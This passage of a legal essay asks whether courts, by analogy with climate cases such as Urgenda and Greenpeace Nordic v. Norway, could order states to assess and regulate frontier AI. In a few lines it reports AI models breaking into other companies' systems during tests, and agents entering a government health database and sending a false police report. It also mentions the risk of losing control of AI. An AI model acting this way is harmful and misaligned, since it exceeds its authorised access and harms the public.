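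The United States has been closer to deadlock. Congress has not regulated frontier AI, and the president has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves. But Democrats won back Congress in November 2026 and say the technology needs regulation (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They take control in January. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so new laws are possible but far from certain. If a court took up a case now because the political process had failed, that might no longer be true by the time it gave judgment.

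For now, the argument that courts should step in because democratic politics has failed is weaker for AI than it was for climate change. The European Union has already passed the AI Act. Its lawmakers have since postponed some of the Act's rules, which may have been unwise, but amending the law shows that they can act. Governments promised to deal with warming in 1992 and had been missing targets for a quarter of a century when the Dutch courts ruled in *Urgenda*, whereas AI has been a prominent political issue for about four years.

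### Harm within one lifetime

Future generations mattered so much in the climate cases because emissions do most of their harm decades later. AI may cause harm sooner. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so during tests, and the public heard about it within weeks or months. If such incidents get worse, today's voters will be among the victims, and they can vote for a party that promises to prevent further incidents. Politicians have a stronger reason to respond to these voters than to consider people who will live in 2090.

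That weakens the case for judges where the harm comes in small, repeated incidents. Frauds and cyberattacks give voters repeated warnings, and a government that ignores them loses support. A catastrophe may come without warning. If people lost control of AI permanently, no later election could correct the mistake. Voters would have to act on predictions, and people tend to discount a disaster that nobody has experienced. The political incentive to prevent it is then almost as weak as it is for climate change, even though the disaster may come much sooner.

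Future people would also lose from such a catastrophe, since many might never be born. But a judge would not need to speak for them, because people now alive have the same interest in preventing it. Foreigners perhaps have the least say. A voter in Zurich or Nairobi has no influence over the governments that could restrain OpenAI or a Chinese developer. Foreigners might turn to an international court, but the Strasbourg Court has refused to hold states responsible to people abroad for their emissions, and it would probably be no more willing to do so for software.

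### The lawsuits so far

No European court appears to have heard a claim that a state must regulate advanced AI. No one seems to have asked a court anywhere to make a government guard against losing control of it. The best-known AI lawsuits are against companies.

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful business practices. It describes incidents such as AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Swenson, the claimants say that they have had to divert resources from other work, and that the companies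 endanger public health and interfere with people's computers. Earlier, in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a resident of Hawaii described a federal suit to keep the company's products out of that state.

Suing the companies avoids part of the secrecy problem, since defendants normally have to hand over relevant documents, but it does little to answer the separation-of-powers objection. A single state judge who granted the San Francisco order would halt much of a national industry while its Chinese competitors carried on, a larger policy decision than any European climate court has taken. California's legislature could at least amend the statute afterwards.

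The closest thing to a claim over state inaction has come from India, where people can go directly to the Supreme Court to enforce constitutional rights on behalf of the public. The court has sometimes filled gaps in the law itself. In *Vishaka* (1997), it wrote binding rules on sexual harassment at work because parliament had passed none, and those rules applied until a statute replaced them in 2013.

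Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, cited *Vishaka* in a petition about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. He asked India's Supreme Court for a national AI regulator, a committee to draft a law within 90 days and a declaration that the government's failure to regulate violated constitutional rights (*Narendra Kumar Goswami versus Union of India & Ors*, 2025). The court sent him to the Delhi High Court, which was already hearing a similar case. The High Court had earlier urged the government to consider legislating and told it, "We as an institution have some limitations" (BOOM's *Delhi High Court Urges Government To Regulate Deepfake AI Amid Growing Concerns*).

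Another petition, by Aarati Sah, came closer to frontier AI because it sought a national authority to license powerful models. The Supreme Court disposed of it in December 2025, after the government said it had published draft rules for comment (The Daily Guardian's *Policing Deepfakes* (2025)). But the draft covered AI-generated content, according to LatestLaws. The judges treated the government's answer to the complaint about deepfakes as a reason not to intervene on licensing either.

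Goswami returned in August 2026 with a petition about the government's own use of AI in areas such as welfare and policing. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports the two reasons Chief Justice Surya Kant gave for declining it: "We are not the experts. And this is a policy domain." These are the objections from competence and legitimacy. In November the court also turned away a petition for protection against manipulation by algorithms, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi said it was "beyond our domain to work out a policy" (Roy, *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*).

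The Chief Justice's reasons apply to most of what Goswami had originally asked for, including binding guidelines within three months and a freeze on new high-risk systems. They apply less well to his main request by the hearing, an order that the government disclose which high-risk AI systems its ministries used or planned to use. Judges can order that disclosure without being experts or setting policy.

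The Gujarat High Court was more willing to ask officials for answers. In March 2026 it questioned how well the authorities were coordinating against deepfakes and whether the police could act in time, and gave the state and central governments until 20 March to respond (Patel (2026), in *India's AI rulebook faces judicial scrutiny over deepfake enforcement*). India already had rules on online content, so the judges could ask how officials were enforcing them without writing their own.

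## Which kinds of court order survive the objections

The Gujarat court's questions about enforcement are an example of a middle position between refusing such cases and making policy. A court taking this position polices the process by which the state decides about a risk, and seldom the decision itself.

This is process-based review, which Judge Eicke had called the Strasbourg Court's usual approach to environmental policy. If a council sets a speed limit of 50 km/h outside a school, for instance, the judge asks whether anyone looked at the accident figures, not whether 30 would be better.

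The Strasbourg Court was moving towards review of process before it decided any climate case. Robert Spano, then one of its judges, argued in *The future of the European Court of human rights* that the Court had spent about forty years on the substance of Convention rights and had since entered a "procedural embedding phase", in which it tries to make national authorities engage with those rights themselves. The British judge Philip Sales (2026) also describes the case law as moving this way in *The Past and the Future of the European Court of Human Rights*.

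### Ten licences in the Barents Sea

The clearest climate example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025). In 2016 Norway gave companies ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth, a Norwegian youth organisation, argued that the government should first have assessed how the oil would affect the climate, including oil exported and burned abroad.

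Norwegian law regulates offshore oil in three stages. The state first opens an area of sea to exploration, after a broad environmental assessment and a public consultation. It then licenses companies to explore, which requires no new assessment. A company that finds oil needs approval for a development plan before it can extract any, and normally has to assess the environmental effects at that point. In December 2020 a majority of Norway's Supreme Court held that the government could leave assessing the emissions from burning exported oil until this last stage.

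The Strasbourg judges accepted much of the campaigners' argument. They held that before a state authorises an activity that might be dangerous to the climate, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and using the best available science (paragraph 318). For oil and gas production, they set minimum requirements (paragraph 319):

- an estimate of the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad;
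- an assessment by the authorities of whether the project is compatible with their legal duties on climate;
- public consultation while all options are still open.

They also agreed that the process behind the 2016 licences was "not fully comprehensive" (paragraph 330). Yet they unanimously found no breach of Article 8. Nobody could extract oil until Norway approved a development plan, and holding an exploration licence did not entitle a company to expect approval.

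The judges had some reason to doubt that the last stage would work. Norwegian ministers could waive the assessment in individual cases, and had apparently approved several projects without assessing emissions from burning the fuel. The judges said that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of assessments (paragraph 332). But Norway's Supreme Court had said that the constitution forbids approval if climate and environmental considerations weigh against it at the time of the decision. The EFTA Court, which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway, had told national judges to undo the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment. The government had also given an official assurance that it would assess combustion emissions for every new plan (paragraph 334).

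Norway therefore won partly because it promised a full assessment before approving a new field. If it approves one without that assessment, the next claimants can rely on the promise and on the minimum requirements in paragraph 319.

Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, object that the Court turned a duty to prevent harm into a policy of "fix it later". This is a good criticism, because by the last stage companies have found the oil and are ready to extract it. A minister can still legally refuse permission, but refusing will be much harder once a company has spent years drilling and a town expects the jobs.

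They also point out that the Court repeated what it had said in KlimaSeniorinnen about states' wide margin of appreciation on means, but left out the narrow margin on aims. It therefore treated oil licensing as a choice of means and never asked whether further exploration was compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Three months earlier, the International Court of Justice had said that granting exploration licences might form part of an internationally wrongful failure to protect the climate. The Strasbourg court had confined the case to procedure, which explains the omission. But Norway could now assess every field properly, count their emissions together, approve them all, and perhaps never face a ruling on whether the total is too high.

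### A right to a plan

The Zurich legal scholar Johannes Reich, in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, also reads KlimaSeniorinnen as largely procedural. In his view, the Court turned the right to private and family life into a right to make states set up, maintain and keep adapting procedures for cutting emissions. The judgment describes these procedures in some detail but gives little guidance on how large the cuts must be. Reich sees the same idea in the Paris Agreement, under which governments publish goals and report on them in the expectation that the process itself will bring emissions down.

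His reading narrows the gap between the majority and Judge Eicke, who would have accepted a procedural breach of Article 8 "at a push". They still differ, because Eicke had in mind access to a court and to information, while the majority wanted a carbon budget and targets. The reading also doesn't fit the whole judgment, because although a duty to set some target, of whatever size, is procedural, the expectation that states reach net neutrality within about three decades concerns the result.

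Reich thinks courts generally lack the expertise to judge targets but are well placed to check whether governments have followed a procedure. He is less sure how much such checks achieve. EU law already imposes broadly similar planning duties, so he asks what judges add by deriving them from a vaguely worded human right. Judges did add something in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and they might add more in a country with no rules on AI. He also fears that climate suits will come to resemble complaints to a supervisory authority, in which courts lose sight of the victims. KlimaSeniorinnen partly supports this fear, since the Court admitted the association's complaint but not those of the women who had described their own difficulties in heatwaves.

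### An inventory or a budget?

Procedure can easily become box-ticking, as with the Swiss emissions figure. Reich quotes the country's national human rights institution, which called it "a simple inventory of planned GHG emissions, not a budget of permissible emissions". He also cites 2026 research that found Swiss plans exceed the country's fair share under almost every method of dividing up what the world can still emit.

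A judge can keep an assessment from becoming a formality by reviewing its quality, but the judge then has to rule on substantive questions again. Suppose a ministry assesses an oilfield that holds 100 million barrels. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the field accounts for about 40 million tonnes, nearly as much as Norway itself emitted in 2024. The ministry then argues that other countries would have sold most of that oil anyway. If 90% of the oil merely replaces foreign oil, the net increase in emissions is 4 million tonnes. If only half does, it is 20 million. A judge who holds that the ministry should have used the lower percentage is deciding a question of energy economics.

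The judge could instead require the ministry to publish its assumption, defend it and show how the result changes under other assumptions. The ministry still makes the decision, and voters can see how much it depends on one guess. This works for most disputes, though judges will still have to reject assumptions that nobody could reasonably hold, and people disagree about which those are. The requirement to assess whether an oil project is compatible with the state's climate duties will raise the same difficulty, because somebody will eventually ask a court whether the authorities' assessment was right.

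Process-based review also gives an international court more influence than its name suggests. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras (2024) argued in a speech that it moves some decision-making towards Strasbourg, if less obviously. Norwegian ministers, for example, still choose whether to drill, but the Court in Strasbourg has now told them what they must count first. Governments also need to know when to expect this kind of review, and the blog Strasbourg Observers (2022) complained that the Court applied it inconsistently. The blog was discussing *Avci v. Denmark*, in which a man born and raised in Denmark challenged his expulsion.

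### Six orders to a country with no AI law

In a hypothetical European country outside the EU, the AI Act does not apply directly. One local company trains frontier models, and the public hospitals use foreign ones. The country has laws on data protection, computer crime and faulty products, but none on frontier AI, and its government has never published an assessment of the risks. An association sues in a national court, relying on the Convention and on a constitutional right to life. In this example, the court accepts the association's right to sue.

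The table sets out six orders the court might make, from the weakest to the strongest, and how well each withstands the three objections.

| Order | Competence | Legitimacy | Effectiveness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the case | Withstands | Withstands | Partly | Ministers have to answer the evidence in public, but the hearing commits them to nothing. |
| Give reasons for not acting | Withstands | Withstands | Partly | The government keeps the decision, and can write its reasons without reconsidering it. |
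| Carry out and publish a risk assessment | Mostly withstands | Withstands | Mostly | Experts study the danger and politicians decide what to do, although companies hold much of the evidence. |
| Enforce the law already in force | Withstands | Withstands | Partly | Parliament has already chosen the rules, but few of them fit frontier AI. |
| Adopt some regulatory framework | Partly | Disputed | Partly | The court must find the danger serious enough to require a law, and parliament can then pass a weak one. |
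| Impose a stated limit or a ban | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | The court must choose an acceptable level of risk that no government has agreed to, and developers can move abroad. |

Ordering a government department to answer a petition can take a court further than it intended. Reich notes that if the Swiss courts had told the environment department to answer the women's petition on its merits, they would later have had to judge, indirectly, climate laws that parliament and the public were still debating. He sees the courts' refusal partly as an attempt to protect themselves from the political attacks that would have followed.

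Judges can reduce this risk by hearing only complaints about existing law, as the European Court of Human Rights did with the Swiss claim under Article 6 (paragraphs 615 and 616). In a country whose climate statute sets targets, courts could still hear many complaints. In the imaginary country, they might hear only a complaint that the data protection authority ignored a leak of patients' records from a hospital's AI system. An order to enforce existing law is therefore one of the most useful in climate cases, but one of the least useful for frontier AI until parliament passes a statute.

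An order to give reasons is useful because public bodies may not otherwise engage with a complaint. The Swiss women had approached several specialised bodies before suing, and none of them dealt with the substance of their complaint (paragraph 637). In the AI case, the minister might respond to such an order by writing that the local company is years away from building anything dangerous. If tests eight months later show otherwise, the association can return to court and ask for the government's current reason.

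An order to assess risk is probably the most valuable one a court could make about AI, though it is harder to specify than the same order about oil. A judge can tell a ministry to multiply the number of barrels by the carbon each one emits, but no similar formula converts the size of an AI model into a number of deaths, so the order would have to focus on how the government carries out the assessment. It could require officials to list the dangers they considered, record where experts disagree, ask developers for their test results, name any company that refuses, and have outsiders review the draft. The Strasbourg Court accepts that a government can decide without complete data on every point, as long as it has carried out appropriate studies (paragraph 539). Some findings would have to stay secret, such as how to get a model to help with a nerve agent.

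Timing the assessment is also harder. In the Norwegian case, as in *Finch*, the project needed official approval, so the law could require an assessment before approval. Nobody in the imaginary country needs approval to train a model, so the court itself would have to set the date. If the assessment comes after the company has trained its model, ministers will face the same commercial pressure that Heri and Jamali describe with oil.

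Climate and AI differ most over orders that set a stated limit. In *Urgenda* the Dutch courts could take their figure from a range that governments had endorsed. A court that capped the computing power used to train a model would have to invent the number, and better engineering might soon make it meaningless. A ban is the only order in the table that would directly stop a dangerous model. The argument for one would be strongest in an emergency like the asteroid in Judge Staton's dissent in *Juliana*, where the government knows about the danger and refuses to respond.

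### Must the state pass some law?

An order to adopt a regulatory framework is the most disputed of the six, because each side can present its position as an ordinary application of existing law. Supporters can cite the long-standing duty to regulate dangerous activities, which the European Court of Human Rights restated in KlimaSeniorinnen (paragraph 538). They would say that training frontier models is a new kind of hazardous business, and that the order leaves parliament every option except doing nothing.

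Opponents have several good replies. A court must first decide that training an AI model is a dangerous activity of this kind. Experts disagree widely about whether frontier AI qualifies, while nobody seriously disputes that a chemical works does. The government will also say it already has a framework, because a hospital that uses a faulty system can be liable under the general law. A judge who finds this inadequate has to explain what is missing, and so begins to write the statute. Paragraph 538 requires the rules to cover licensing, so a judge who took it literally would require a licensing system for AI developers, which even the EU's AI Act does not impose.

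Article 6 cannot be used to demand new laws, so the association would also have to rely on the right to life or Article 8, where Eicke and the majority disagreed about how far the state's duties go.

A similar order is easier to defend for climate change, because a court can compare a country's legislation with the agreed goal of carbon neutrality and identify what is missing.

A court should probably order an assessment first and consider ordering a framework only afterwards. Suppose the government's own study concludes that criminals could use the local company's model to attack hospitals, and that no law requires the company to guard it against theft. The court could then tell the state to respond to its own finding with binding rules of some kind, without having to work out for itself how dangerous AI is. The German judges in *Kalkar* reasoned similarly when they linked the duty to act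 to the political bodies' own judgement of the danger.

This approach gives ministers a reason to write reassuring assessments. Outside review would help, though the government might choose the reviewers. If Parliament read the study, debated it and voted against any new law, an order would override a considered decision. A court should probably accept the vote unless it leaves people with no meaningful protection.

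### Leaving room for mistakes

Judges will sometimes be wrong about a new technology, so they should prefer orders that are easy to correct. A declaration that the government has broken the law is the mildest such order. Strasbourg judgments are broadly declaratory, although the Court occasionally indicates the type of measure it expects (paragraph 656). A declaration would suit a finding that the country needs some framework for AI, because parliament could decide how to respond. The drawback is that a reluctant government may do nothing.

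A court can order the state to act by a deadline and let the state choose how to meet it. The length of the deadline matters more for AI than for climate change. In *Neubauer*, the German legislature had 21 months to plan its emissions cuts after 2030, which was reasonable for a target nine years away. Frontier models might change radically in that time. Six months would be long enough for a first assessment, which officials could improve later.

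National judges can also appoint their own experts. In the Norwegian case, the campaigners complained that the Supreme Court had refused to admit their expert evidence and had then described temperature projections inaccurately. A neutral expert might have prevented such a dispute. Neutral experts are harder to find for AI because many of the best-informed people work for the developers or take money from them, so a court should make candidates disclose their interests. It should also ask them narrow questions, such as "Did the government leave out any danger that specialists take seriously?", because an expert asked "Is this model safe?" may have to guess. Specialists can check one another's answers to the narrow question, and a wrong answer usually leads only to an unnecessary chapter in a report.

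A duty to repeat the assessment protects against mistakes in both directions. If the danger is smaller than the judges thought, the next study gives parliament a reason to relax the rules, and if it is greater, the association has new evidence. An interval of several years may be enough for climate targets, but for frontier AI the government should probably repeat the assessment every year and after any serious incident. Officials may come to treat a yearly report as a formality, so the court could let its order lapse after three years unless the association shows that the order is still useful.
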